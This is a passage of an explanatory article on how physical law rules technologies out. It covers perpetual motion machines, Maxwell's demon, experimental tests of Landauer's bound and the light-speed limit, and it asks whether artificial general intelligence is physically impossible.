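# Technologies ruled out by physical law, and whether artificial general intelligence is one of them

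## What does it mean for physical law to rule a technology out?

A law of physics rules a technology out when no device, however well designed, could do the job without breaking that law. This is why some technologies that people have wanted for centuries do not exist. Many others are missing only because nobody has worked out how to build them. The two kinds of failure can look alike to an onlooker, since both leave a long record of promises and no working machine.

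Inventors have often promised a wheel that turns forever while doing useful work, and a power station that makes cheap electricity from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Neither exists, but physical law rules out only the wheel. It would have to give out energy that it never took in, and nothing can create energy, so better bearings or a cleverer arrangement of weights would not help. The Sun has fused hydrogen for more than four billion years, and hydrogen bombs release fusion energy on Earth, but engineers still lack a plant that holds extremely hot fuel together for long enough and at a price that can compete with other power stations. It is reasonable to doubt that they will ever build one, but that doubt is about cost and skill, which money and effort can change.

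The same distinction applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people now expect and some call impossible. AGI is an artificial system that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though definitions differ and some add physical work. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "impossible" means.

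### Four cases

A goal is a result somebody wants, and a route is one way of getting it. Given this distinction, most technologies that do not exist fall into one of four cases.

A goal is excluded if no device could reach it without breaking a law of nature. One example is a phone that runs forever on a single charge. The phone gives off energy as light, heat and radio waves, and its battery holds only a fixed amount.

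An excluded route is a way of reaching a goal that would break a physical law, though other ways may remain open. For example, opening the refrigerator in a closed kitchen warms the room instead of cooling it. The refrigerator moves heat from its inside to the coils on its back, which are in the same kitchen, and its motor adds the heat of the electricity it uses. An air conditioner can cool the same kitchen because its hot side is outdoors.

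A goal is out of practical reach when every known law allows it but it needs resources that nobody can foreseeably obtain. One example is turning a scrambled egg back into the raw egg it was, molecule by molecule. The second law of thermodynamics allows this. It requires only that the total disorder (entropy) of a closed system not fall, and a machine could restore order in the egg by creating more disorder elsewhere, as a freezer does when it makes ice. But the machine would need a record of where some 10²⁴ molecules had been, and a way to put them back.

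The last case is engineering difficulty, where a goal is consistent with every known law but has not been reached for lack of knowledge, money or effort. Examples are a cure for the common cold and cheap fusion power. The border between engineering difficulty and what is out of practical reach is a matter of judgement, and it moves as people get richer and learn more. Goals that physical law excludes stay excluded unless physicists turn out to have a law wrong.

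Physical impossibility is different from logical impossibility. Davis's *Impossibility* gives the perpetual motion machine as an example of the first and the square circle as an example of the second. The idea of a wheel that creates energy contains no contradiction, and one can imagine a universe with such wheels. The description of a square circle contradicts itself, so no universe could contain one.

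Logic can nevertheless limit what devices can do. *Physical unknowables* gives the general halting problem as a task that no physical device could perform, because success would lead to a paradox. The problem is to determine, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and runs forever if it would stop or stops if it would run forever. When given its own text, D would stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops, so H cannot exist. This proof is as certain as anything in mathematics, but it covers only devices that are equivalent to computer programs, and whether every possible device is equivalent to one is a question for physics.

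### Kaku's three classes and Deutsch's two

The physicist Michio Kaku, writing in the magazine Prospect, drew the lines differently, sorting "impossible" technologies into three classes. Class I impossibilities break no known law and may become possible within a few decades to a century. His examples are invisibility, teleportation, force fields, telepathy and starships, and according to the science news site ZME Science he also includes humanoid robots. Class II impossibilities, such as time travel and faster-than-light travel through wormholes (shortcuts through space and time), also do not seem to break any law, but they might take centuries or millennia. Class III impossibilities, such as perpetual motion machines and precognition (seeing the future), break the known laws and could become possible only if physics were revised.

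Class III matches the excluded goals. The other two classes match the fourfold division less well, because Kaku separates them by guessing when a technology might become possible. A wormhole, which he says needs a "truly staggering" amount of energy, may always be out of practical reach, or an unknown law may forbid it. Class II covers both possibilities.

Kaku also has no class for cases where physical law excludes one route to a technology but not the technology itself, although his best example is such a case. He used to teach his optics students that invisibility was impossible. Snell's law describes how light bends when it enters a material such as glass, and light would have to travel faster than relativity allows to bend around an object and hide it. In 2006 physicists at Duke University and Imperial College made an object invisible to microwaves by surrounding it with rings of copper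 and other materials that contained tiny circuits. Snell's law assumes a uniform material, which the rings were not, and the result did not violate relativity. Kaku had ruled out one route to invisibility and wrongly concluded that invisibility itself was impossible.

David Deutsch, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, uses only two classes. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light*, he claims that for any conceivable transformation of physical objects "in a given time with given resources", either a law of nature forbids it or people could achieve it given the right knowledge. For example, faster-than-light communication is forbidden, while turning air and water into trees is achievable with knowledge contained in the trees' genes.

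He argues by contradiction, supposing that physical law allows some transformation but that no technology could ever bring it about, whatever anyone knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Every regularity has an explanation, and this one's would have to be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the supposition that physical law allows it.

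Deutsch's argument depends on the premise that every regularity has an explanation, which is a philosophical commitment that no experiment establishes. The word "testable" is also open to doubt, because people can observe that every attempt so far has failed with the knowledge they had, but not that every attempt would fail with all possible knowledge. Even if the premise and the claim of testability are both accepted, the argument does not guarantee that anybody will ever find the right knowledge.

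| Case | Example | Kaku | Deutsch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded goal | A phone that runs forever on one charge | Class III | Forbidden |
| Excluded route | Cooling a closed kitchen with an open refrigerator | No class of its own | This way forbidden, the goal achievable |
| Out of practical reach | Restoring a scrambled egg molecule by molecule | Class II, at the nearest | Depends on the time and resources allowed |
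| Engineering difficulty | A cure for the common cold | Class I | Achievable with the right knowledge |

The main disagreement with Deutsch is over the third row of the table. Because he fixes the time and resources in advance, he doesn't need a separate category for things that physical law allows but that would take too much of either. Restoring the egg is presumably forbidden with one afternoon and a kitchen, but it is achievable with enough time and resources. That is consistent, but a forecaster has to know how much time and what resources people will actually have.

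Landgrebe and Smith pose a harder problem for Deutsch. They describe themselves as strict materialists, but they see a mathematical obstacle to artificial general intelligence. They argue that a computer can only run models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in its surroundings. If Deutsch is right, an obstacle that no future knowledge could remove would have to follow from a law of nature. So either this obstacle follows from a law that somebody should be able to state, or it is less permanent than Landgrebe and Smith believe, or Deutsch's argument fails.

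Some philosophers doubt that it matters much whether a technology is possible in principle. Putnam, in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, wondered whether the "in principle" question about artificial intelligence was really the important one to discuss. A blunter remark, attributed to Jerry Fodor, is that what is possible in principle bakes no bread. This is a fair complaint about forecasts, since knowing that no law forbids cheap fusion power does not bring the first power station any closer. Knowing that a law forbids a technology is more useful. Someone who knows that energy conservation rules out a machine can reject it without inspecting it, and a forecaster can put nearly all of the probability on "never".

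### Four questions

To place a technology in one of the four cases, one can ask four questions. Does the goal have a precise definition? Which law supposedly forbids it? Does that law forbid the goal itself, or only one way of achieving it? Does it already happen in nature?

When a goal is vague, the same words can describe something easy or something hopeless. A hen can turn scrambled egg back into whole egg by eating it and laying another, but restoring the original egg is hopeless. Teleportation is similarly ambiguous. Kaku puts it in Class I because physicists at the University of Vienna teleported a photon 600 metres across the Danube, but he puts teleporting an entire person in Class II.

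The difficulty is greater for AGI because people disagree about what general intelligence is. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes it as the kind of intelligence that evolved in humans and underlies the full range of human cognitive achievement. A system could perhaps do most human intellectual work without that kind of intelligence. An argument that no machine can reproduce everything a brain does would not rule out such a system, unless the work requires all of it. Landgrebe and Smith believe that at least dialogue and open-ended adaptation to new situations require everything a brain does.

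Asking which physical law forbids a technology helps avoid the common mistake of calling a problem impossible because one has no idea how to solve it. Davis points out that the lack of a known solution gives nothing like the guarantee that thermodynamics gives against perpetual motion. Centuries of failed attempts are some evidence that a problem is hard, but they don't show what the obstacle is.

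After someone names a law that seems to forbid a technology, we still need to check exactly what the law rules out. *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?* (Wolfram, 2009) uses an example from mathematics to separate real impossibility from a limit of technique. Mathematicians proved in the 1800s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every quintic, an equation in which the highest power of the unknown is the fifth. But a finite formula does exist if we also allow elliptic functions, a richer set of mathematical tools. The proof therefore ruled out only one way of solving quintics, whereas the halting problem can't be solved by adding more of the same kind of machinery.

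If nature or people already do something, no physical law forbids it. Such a case is called an existence proof. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, and the Sun is one for fusion. An existence proof is evidence about a proposed technology only to the extent that the two are alike. The Sun holds its fuel together with the gravity of about 330,000 Earth masses, so it shows that fusion can release energy but is almost no help in estimating the price of a power station. Human brains also show that matter can be generally intelligent, but not that people can build an artificial system that is, or what it would cost.

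### Why some laws are firmer than others

All four questions depend on the laws of physics, and physicists are not equally confident in every law. Most laws describe what will happen if somebody does a certain thing, but Crease (2007) explains in *No-way physics* that a few state that something cannot happen at all. He calls these "postulates of impotence", a term from the mathematician Edmund Whittaker. Whittaker held that no finite number of experiments yields such a postulate directly. He described it as "the assertion of a conviction" that every attempt of a certain kind will fail, even if there are infinitely many ways to try.

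The conviction still has grounds. Whittaker regarded thermodynamics as a set of deductions from its postulates of impotence, so a successful calculation about an engine or a chemical reaction is also an indirect test of them. Serious attacks on the postulates help as well. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature that opens and shuts a door between two halves of a box so that only fast molecules collect on one side. Heat would then flow to that side in breach of the second law, and physicists came to understand the law better by trying to work out what was wrong with the scheme.

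Conservation of energy is about as secure as a law can be. In laboratory physics it follows from the more basic fact that the laws of physics do not change over time, as the mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918. The second law of thermodynamics rests on statistics. If ten molecules move at random in a box, the chance of finding all ten in the left half at a given moment is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For a hundred molecules it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a litre of air holds more than 10²² of them. The law can therefore fail briefly for a handful of molecules, but for anything the size of an engine such failures are too rare to matter in practice.

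Physicists have no serious doubt that the light-speed limit prevents a spacecraft from overtaking a light beam travelling beside it. They are less sure that the limit rules out shortcuts. Kaku notes that Einstein's equations have solutions that contain wormholes, and it is still an open question whether a traveller could ever use one as a shortcut.

Kaku thinks physicists can nonetheless tell the improbable from the truly impossible, because they know the basic laws over "forty three orders of magnitude", from the inside of the proton to the expanding universe (quoted in *physics of impossible 3*, 2010, a blog post on his book). Wolfram is less confident, and argues that even a complete theory of physics might leave people unable to work out what it allows. Some systems have no shortcut to their outcome, so the only way to learn what they do is to follow them step by step. It could turn out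 that no finite procedure can determine whether any arrangement of matter evolves into a large wormhole. Deutsch's two classes might then cover every technology, but nobody could say which class a given technology belonged to.

General claims about computation are the least secure. The one that matters most for AGI is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Wolfram suspects that no real device can compute what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot, but he says that nobody will know until physicists have a fundamental theory. Landgrebe and Smith rightly stress that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. This weakens any argument that AGI must be possible because brains are physical, but it does not establish a law that forbids AGI, because the principle could fail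 for some physical systems without affecting anything that brains do.

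## Why can no perpetual motion machine work?

A perpetual motion machine is a device that would do useful work forever without using up any supply of energy. Physics allows motion that lasts a long time without doing such work. A planet circles its star for billions of years, but harnessing it to pump water or charge a battery would shrink its orbit.

Inventors have proposed two kinds of perpetual motion machine. A machine of the first kind would give out more energy than it took in, which would break the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy. A machine of the second kind would conserve energy but break the second law by taking heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning all of it into work. A ship with such a machine could cross the Atlantic on heat drawn from the sea, leaving slightly colder water behind it.

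### Bhāskara's wheel

Around 1150 the Indian mathematician Bhāskara II described a wheel with curved or tilted spokes, each partly filled with mercury. As the wheel turned, the mercury was supposed to run outwards on the falling side and inwards on the rising side. Because a weight turns a wheel more strongly the farther it is from the axle, the falling side was expected to keep the wheel turning. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, a review of machines that sustain their own rhythm, finds the same idea in a 13th-century design by the French draftsman Villard de Honnecourt and in one by the Marquess of Worcester from about 1640, and people still build such wheels.

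To see why the wheel fails, suppose the mercury in one spoke is replaced with a 1-kilogram weight that travels 1 metre from the axle on the way down and half a metre from it on the way up. Gravity does 9.8 joules of work on the weight for every metre it falls and removes the same amount of energy for every metre it rises.

| Stage of the turn | Change in height | Work done by gravity |
|---|---|---|
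| Down the outer path, from 1 m above the axle to 1 m below | −2.0 m | +19.6 J |
| Inwards at the bottom, to 0.5 m below the axle | +0.5 m | −4.9 J |
| Up the inner path, to 0.5 m above the axle | +1.0 m | −9.8 J |
| Outwards at the top, to 1 m above the axle | +0.5 m | −4.9 J |
| Full turn | 0 | 0 |

Gravity does no net work on the weight over a full turn, because its work depends only on the difference in height between start and finish. The inventor finds a gain of 9.8 joules per turn by counting only the long way down and the short way up, which leaves out the 9.8 joules needed to shift the weight in at the bottom and out at the top. Shifting the weight at other points of the circle changes the separate amounts of work, but they still add up to zero. The same holds for every drop of mercury in every spoke, and friction at the axle then takes a little energy each turn until the wheel stops.

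Worcester's wheel does not even start by itself. The weights on the right always hang farther from the axle than those on the left, but there are fewer of them. Jenkins counts eighteen on the right, twenty on the left and two in line with the axle, and the twenty exactly balance the eighteen.

### Why energy is conserved

That calculation rules out machines driven by gravity, but inventors have also tried magnets, floats and electric motors. The general argument comes from Noether's theorem, which derives the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws of physics do not change over time.

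Suppose the laws did change, and gravity were slightly weaker every morning than in the afternoon. Lifting a kilogram 10 metres in the morning, against a force of 9.7 newtons, would take 97 joules. Lowering it in the afternoon, when the force was 9.8 newtons, would return 98. Each day's cycle would produce a joule from nothing, so a law that changed over time in this way would make a perpetual motion machine of the first kind possible.

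For a mechanical device the proof of the theorem takes a few lines. Jenkins begins with the Lagrangian L, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and from which the equations of motion follow. If the q's are the positions of the machine's parts and the q̇'s are their speeds, the energy is

H = Σ q̇ (∂L/∂q̇) − L.

Differentiating H and substituting the equations of motion cancels every term except one, leaving dH/dt = −∂L/∂t. Here ∂L/∂t is the rate at which the Lagrangian L changes with time when the positions and speeds stay fixed. If it is zero, H never changes. A machine that had more energy each time its parts returned to the same positions would therefore need a Lagrangian that depends on time.

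A tidal power station takes its energy from the Earth's rotation, which the tides slow very slightly, so it is not a counterexample. The pull it uses changes through the day because the Moon's position changes, while the law of gravity stays the same. Light that left distant galaxies billions of years ago lets astronomers check whether the laws themselves have changed, and it shows atoms behaving as they do now, to within the accuracy of the measurements. Physicists have occasionally doubted energy conservation, most famously over a form of radioactivity called beta decay, but the principle has held up.

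### Work from a single reservoir of heat

The Atlantic ship would conserve energy, but it would violate the second law of thermodynamics. In Lord Kelvin's version of that law, no process can have as its only result the conversion of heat from a source at one temperature into work. Jenkins describes this as the systematic statement of an observed fact. Physicists have not fully explained why work can turn completely into heat but heat cannot turn completely into work, which is part of the problem of the arrow of time.

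Entropy lets us calculate the limit implied by Kelvin's statement. A body that gives up heat Q at absolute temperature T loses entropy Q/T, and a body that receives the heat gains Q/T at its own temperature. Work carries no entropy. Suppose an engine takes 1,000 joules from a boiler at 500 K (227 °C) and releases waste heat into surroundings at 300 K (27 °C). The boiler loses 1,000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin of entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least 2 joules per kelvin, which takes 600 joules at 300 K. That leaves at most 400 joules for work, an efficiency of 40 per cent.

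The general formula for the limit, 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), goes back to the French engineer Sadi Carnot. A friction-free engine that ran infinitely slowly would reach this limit. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) derives the efficiency of a real engine as Carnot's value minus a correction proportional to the entropy the engine produces. An engine that was 50 per cent efficient with the same boiler would release only 500 joules to the surroundings, raising their entropy by 1.67 joules per kelvin while the boiler's fell by 2.

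For the ship both temperatures are the same, so the formula gives zero. Its engine would lower the sea's entropy by taking heat from it, and there would be no colder body whose entropy could rise to compensate.

Some devices seem to run on nothing but their surroundings because they use differences in pressure or humidity, and they would stop if those differences disappeared. James Cox's clock, built in the 1760s, wound itself using changes in atmospheric pressure, and Cox advertised it as a perpetual motion machine. A drinking-bird toy uses a difference in humidity and nods until the water in its glass has evaporated.

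### Maxwell's demon

The second law is a statement about averages, so a device that handled molecules one at a time might get round it. Maxwell first described such a device in a letter of December 1867, as a creature operating a trapdoor, and Kelvin later named it a demon. The demon would sort fast molecules from slow ones without doing work, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference.

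The simplest version replaces the demon with a tiny door on a spring. The Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski showed that this fails because a door light enough for a single molecule to push open is also light enough for heat to shake open at random, so molecules leak back as often as they get through. A successful demon would have to observe the molecules and act on what it found.

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a cylinder of volume V, in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in and slides a partition into the middle. It hangs a weight on the partition so that the molecule, pushing into the empty half, lifts it. The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the work from an expansion between V/2 and V is

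W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Heat from the surroundings supplies all of it. At the end the molecule has the whole cylinder again and the demon can start over, which makes the device a machine of the second kind.

Szilard suspected that the measurement produces enough entropy to preserve the second law. Most physicists now think the entropy comes from clearing the demon's memory. After each cycle the memory holds a record, "left" or "right", which the demon must clear to complete a true cycle. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that clearing a memory always releases heat. A one-bit memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. After a reset it certainly holds 0, so its entropy is zero. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory lost, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of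 heat. This is Landauer's bound, and it equals the most work that Szilard's engine can deliver per cycle. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, argued that measurement can in principle be done without releasing heat, so that erasure is the step that cancels the work gained.

The derivation assumes the second law in order to defend it. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton therefore objected that Landauer's principle is either unnecessary or insufficient to rule out the demon. Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, calls this the objection of greatest merit. It is fair, because someone who doubted the second law would learn from Landauer where entropy must increase if the law holds, but would gain no new reason to believe the law.

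Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, derives a minimum entropy increase without using the concept of information. He counts the microscopic states that a device can occupy and finds that entropy must rise whenever one fixed procedure resets a memory and leaves the surroundings in the same state regardless of what the memory held. He thinks this is the smaller part of the total increase, since at the scale of molecules most of the entropy comes from suppressing the random jostling that would otherwise spoil each step. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, also rejects Bennett's account and argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle defeats the demon. All of these authors think that the demon fails, but they disagree about which step defeats it.

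Experimenters have built demons. One group used a single extra electron on a pair of tiny metal islands in place of Szilard's molecule. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues report that this device extracted kT ln 2 of work per bit from the surrounding heat, with a fidelity of 75 per cent. In another experiment, the demon was a microwave cavity that recorded the state of a superconducting circuit. The circuit's entropy fell as it gave up work, and the cavity's memory had to be reset before the cycle could repeat.

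### Measuring Landauer's bound

This heat is far too small for a thermometer to measure, which is partly why nobody tested the bound for fifty years. Antoine Bérut and his colleagues published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The team stored one bit in the position of a glass bead about two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser beam switching between two spots 10,000 times a second held the bead in one of two wells, left for 0 and right for 1.

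To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the left, and then raised the barrier again. The procedure was the same whichever well the bead started in. A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times a second, and the researchers calculated the heat from the drag force and the distance the bead moved. Slower erasures released less heat. When the researchers fitted a curve to the average heat and extended it to infinitely slow erasure, it levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT.

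The bead sometimes hopped back before the barrier was up again, and the averages include only the runs that ended on the left. The researchers used a simulation to estimate the heat from moving the barrier, which came to about a tenth of Landauer's bound. The result agrees with the bound, but with error bars of 0.15 kT on each point, it is not a very precise test.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) ran a better test in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They held a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide in a virtual trap with two wells. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer located the particle in a camera image and applied the voltage that would push it as real wells would. This allowed a barrier of 13 kT between the wells, high enough to stop stray hops. The limiting energy needed for erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control experiment, the researchers lowered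 and raised the barrier in the same way but left out the tilt that drives the particle into a chosen well, so it ended in either well at random. The energy needed fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the most persuasive part of the work because it links the heat to the erasure rather than to moving the barrier.

*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a generalised form of the principle that goes beyond single bits. The researchers cooled two clouds of rubidium atoms close to absolute zero, suddenly cut the link between them, and tracked for up to 65 milliseconds how entropy and energy moved between one stretch of the cloud and the rest. The measurements matched calculations from quantum field theory. The experiment did not erase any memory.

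The most surprising result is an apparent violation of the Landauer bound. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) used a vibrating cantilever, like a microscopic diving board, as the memory. A feedback circuit switched the voltage each time the cantilever crossed the midpoint, which created two potential wells. When the circuit switched exactly at the midpoint, slow erasure took the Landauer amount of energy. When it waited until the cantilever had gone slightly past the midpoint, each crossing drew energy out of the cantilever and cooled its motion, and erasure took only 78 per cent of the bound for the room's temperature.

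Dago and Bellon do not claim to have violated the second law. To apply the delay, the circuit has to store which side the board came from. That memory acts as a Maxwell's demon, and their total leaves out the work of erasing it. They illustrate this with a delay so long that the board would never leave its first well. The measured work would then be zero, but clearing the circuit's record of the side would take exactly kT ln 2.

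According to *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019), most of these tests count the energy that passes between the particle and its surroundings but leave out the work of controlling the trap, which is at least several kT. Jun and colleagues state that they also exclude the camera, the computer and the lamp. The experiments therefore support the bound as a limit on one exchange of heat, and no laboratory has erased a bit using only kT ln 2 in total. This doesn't help a perpetual motion machine, which would have to supply the omitted energy too. The omission matters more for computers, whose switching operations used about 1,000 kT when Jun and colleagues wrote.

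### Apparent exceptions

A current in a superconducting ring flows without a battery, and measurements suggest it would take more than 100,000 years to die away. But its magnetic field holds only the energy supplied to start the current, and drawing on that energy weakens the current, so the ring cannot power a machine indefinitely.

Some physicists dispute the accepted theory of superconductors. *Belief in thermodynamics has provoked false thermodynamics of superconductors* (2026) argues that the way a superconductor expels a magnetic field violates the second law, and that experts deny this because of a centuries-old belief that perpetual motion is impossible. But ordinary thermodynamics correctly predicts how much a metal's heat capacity jumps at the transition, given the strength of the magnetic field that destroys its superconductivity. Making a superconductor deliver net work from heat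 at one temperature would decide the matter, but no one has done it.

Theorists have also proposed a ring that would rotate forever because of the zero-point energy that quantum theory assigns to empty space. In *Rotating Casimir systems* (2012), the proposed ring is a carbon nanotube in a magnetic field, and the calculation agrees with thermodynamics because no energy passes in or out. Stopping such a ring would take work, according to the related *Zero-point fluctuations in rotation* (2013), so the ring could not power anything.

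Time crystals can also look like perpetual motion machines. In 2012 the physicist Frank Wilczek suggested that a system in its state of lowest energy might repeat a motion for ever, as an ordinary crystal repeats a pattern in space. Haruki Watanabe and Masaki Oshikawa proved in 2015 that a broad class of systems in equilibrium cannot do so. The time crystals that laboratories have made since then are driven by regular pulses of laser light or microwaves, and they repeat at a multiple of the pulse period. They rely on this outside supply of energy and produce no surplus.

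Very small systems can break the second law for a moment. In the experiments of Bérut and of Jun, some single erasures took less work than Landauer's bound, and a few drew energy from the water. The Jarzynski equality limits how far this can go. For a device that starts in equilibrium with its surroundings and whose controls run through a fixed cycle, the average of e^(−W/kT) equals 1, where W is the work put in. The average of W therefore cannot be negative, and the chance of gaining more than n times kT in one cycle is at most e⁻ⁿ. For 10 kT, the chance is at most about one in 22,000. For one joule, which is about 2.4 × 10²⁰ kT, it is at most one in a number with about 10²⁰ digits.

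Keeping the lucky cycles and cancelling the unlucky ones would require a device that can tell them apart, which would be another Maxwell's demon. Living cells seem to contain many such devices. According to *Will a Large Complex System be a Maxwell Demon?* (2026), one part of a larger system can take in heat from its surroundings in an apparent breach of the second law, but a flow of information between the parts compensates for this, so the total entropy does not fall.

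The expanding universe is an exception to the simple form of energy conservation. The oldest light has stretched about 1,100-fold in wavelength since it set out, and each of its photons has lost energy in the same proportion. That energy has not been transferred to anything else. This does not contradict Noether's theorem, which derives energy conservation from the condition that physics stays the same over time, because expanding space does not meet that condition. The cosmologist Edward Harrison argued in 1995 that a string tied to a receding galaxy could in principle do work as it unwound. The expansion is irrelevant to a machine on a workbench, because atoms, the Earth and the galaxy are bound together and do not expand with the universe.

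### How the exclusion came to be trusted

People relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion long before physicists formulated the law of conservation of energy. In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used it to work out how weights balance on slopes. He imagined a loop of fourteen equal balls draped over a triangular block with one slope twice as long as the other. Four balls lay on the long slope, two lay on the short slope, and eight hung below. If the four pulled harder than the two, the loop would begin to slide. After moving by one ball, it would be arranged exactly as before, so it would slide for ever. Stevin took this to be absurd and concluded that the loop stays still. Since the eight hanging balls pull equally on both sides, he correctly inferred that four balls on the long slope balance two on the short one.

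Carnot's theorem rested on the same premise, so physicists believed perpetual motion was impossible before they could justify that belief. But in two centuries of engine building, no one has built an engine that exceeds Carnot's limit on efficiency.

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion, squaring the circle, doubling the cube or trisecting the angle. It turned out to be right about all four, although at the time it had only a long run of failures to go on and no proof that any of them was impossible. Mathematicians proved the three geometric constructions impossible in 1837 and 1882, and physicists established the law of energy conservation in the 1840s.

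Demonstrations had been unreliable evidence. In the early 18th century, the German inventor Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, showed dignitaries a turning wheel. Its casing hid the mechanism, and competent observers found no trick before he destroyed it in 1727. Charles Redheffer charged Americans admission to see his machine until 1813, when the engineer Robert Fulton examined it in New York. Fulton pulled away some strips of wood and found a belt running through the wall to an attic, where a man was turning a crank.

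Some inventors were probably sincere. Garabed Giragossian, an Armenian immigrant in Boston, persuaded the US Congress that he had a source of free energy, and in February 1918 it passed a resolution that provided for a committee of scientists to examine his engine. The committee reported on 1 July that the engine's principles were unsound. The engine seems to have been a heavy flywheel that a small motor slowly brought up to speed and that then released its energy in a burst. A 100-watt motor that runs for 100 seconds can store at most 10,000 joules in the wheel. If the wheel releases them in one second, its output is 10,000 watts, a hundred times the motor's power, but it releases no more energy than the motor supplied.

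In 1979 the American inventor Joseph Newman applied for a patent on an electric motor that he said gave out more energy than it took from its batteries. The Patent Office rejected the application in 1983, and Newman sued. The court appointed William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents, to advise it. After weighing affidavits and opinions, Schuyler called the evidence for Newman's claim overwhelming. The judge nonetheless sent the machine to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. The Bureau spent months measuring the power going in and the power coming out, and reported in June 1986 that the output was below the input from the batteries in every case. At a Senate hearing that July, Newman refused to let independent experts test the machine. In *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, upheld the Patent Office's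 rejection.

### What patent offices require now

The US Patent and Trademark Office does not ordinarily ask for a working model, but its manual for examiners makes an exception for perpetual motion. An examiner can reject the application because a device that cannot operate has no utility. The applicant may respond with evidence that would convince a skilled person that the device more likely than not works as claimed. The British patent office treats machines that clearly contradict established physical laws as having no industrial application, and it rejected at least two patent applications for such machines in 2006.

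Examiners still make mistakes. In 2002 the US patent office granted Tom Bearden and his co-inventors a patent on a "motionless electromagnetic generator", which Bearden said could power a load and keep itself running on energy from the vacuum. The American Physical Society protested, and the office said it would re-examine the patent and change how it recruits examiners.

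## Does relativity rule out faster-than-light travel?

Relativity forbids some kinds of faster-than-light travel more firmly than others. Crease counts the prohibition among the postulates of impotence, along with the first two laws of thermodynamics. But "faster-than-light travel" can mean pushing an object past the speed of light, sending a message faster than light, or reaching a distant star soon, and an argument that rules out one of these may not rule out another.

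Light crosses empty space at about 300,000 kilometres per second, a speed physicists write as c. Einstein built special relativity in 1905 on the assumption that the laws of physics, including the value of c, are the same for everyone who moves at a steady velocity. Most of the limits on faster-than-light travel follow from that assumption.

### Pushing an object past the speed of light

In Newton's physics the energy of a moving object is ½mv², so 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules would bring a kilogram to the speed of light, and a little more would take it past. In relativity the energy of motion is

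E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

The quantity γ, called the Lorentz factor, is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c.

| Speed | γ | Energy needed for 1 kg | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 2.29 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 28 megatons |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 131 megatons |
| 0.9999c | 70.7 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ J | 1,500 megatons |

Accelerating an object from 0.99c to 0.9999c increases its speed by 1 per cent and its kinetic energy more than elevenfold. Reaching c would take infinite energy, so a better engine would not help. Particle accelerators routinely confirm this relationship between speed and energy. The Large Hadron Collider gives each proton about 7,000 times its rest energy (mc²), and the protons still travel about 3 metres per second slower than light.

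The formula does not exclude a particle that has always moved faster than light and so never had to cross the barrier, but nobody has detected one. According to *A note on a new paradox in superluminal signalling* (Perepelitsa, 2017), the physicist George Sudarshan developed the hypothesis of such particles in 1959, and Gerald Feinberg later named them tachyons.

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment briefly seemed to have detected particles travelling faster than light. Its physicists timed neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, on a 730-kilometre trip from CERN in Geneva to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds before light would have, a lead of 18 metres. The team had already spent months looking for an error, and asked other physicists to help find one.

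There was already strong reason to doubt the result, because in 1987 detectors had recorded neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away. If those neutrinos had travelled faster than light by the same proportion, about one part in 40,000, they would have arrived about four years before the light. They arrived only a few hours before it, because the light was delayed inside the star. Early in 2012 the OPERA team found a loose fibre-optic connector in the link between a GPS receiver and the underground clock. It delayed the timing signal by around 70 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and the neutrinos appeared to be early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had partly offset the first. After correcting for both, the team found that the neutrinos' speed matched that of light, within measurement error.

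### Sending a message that outruns light

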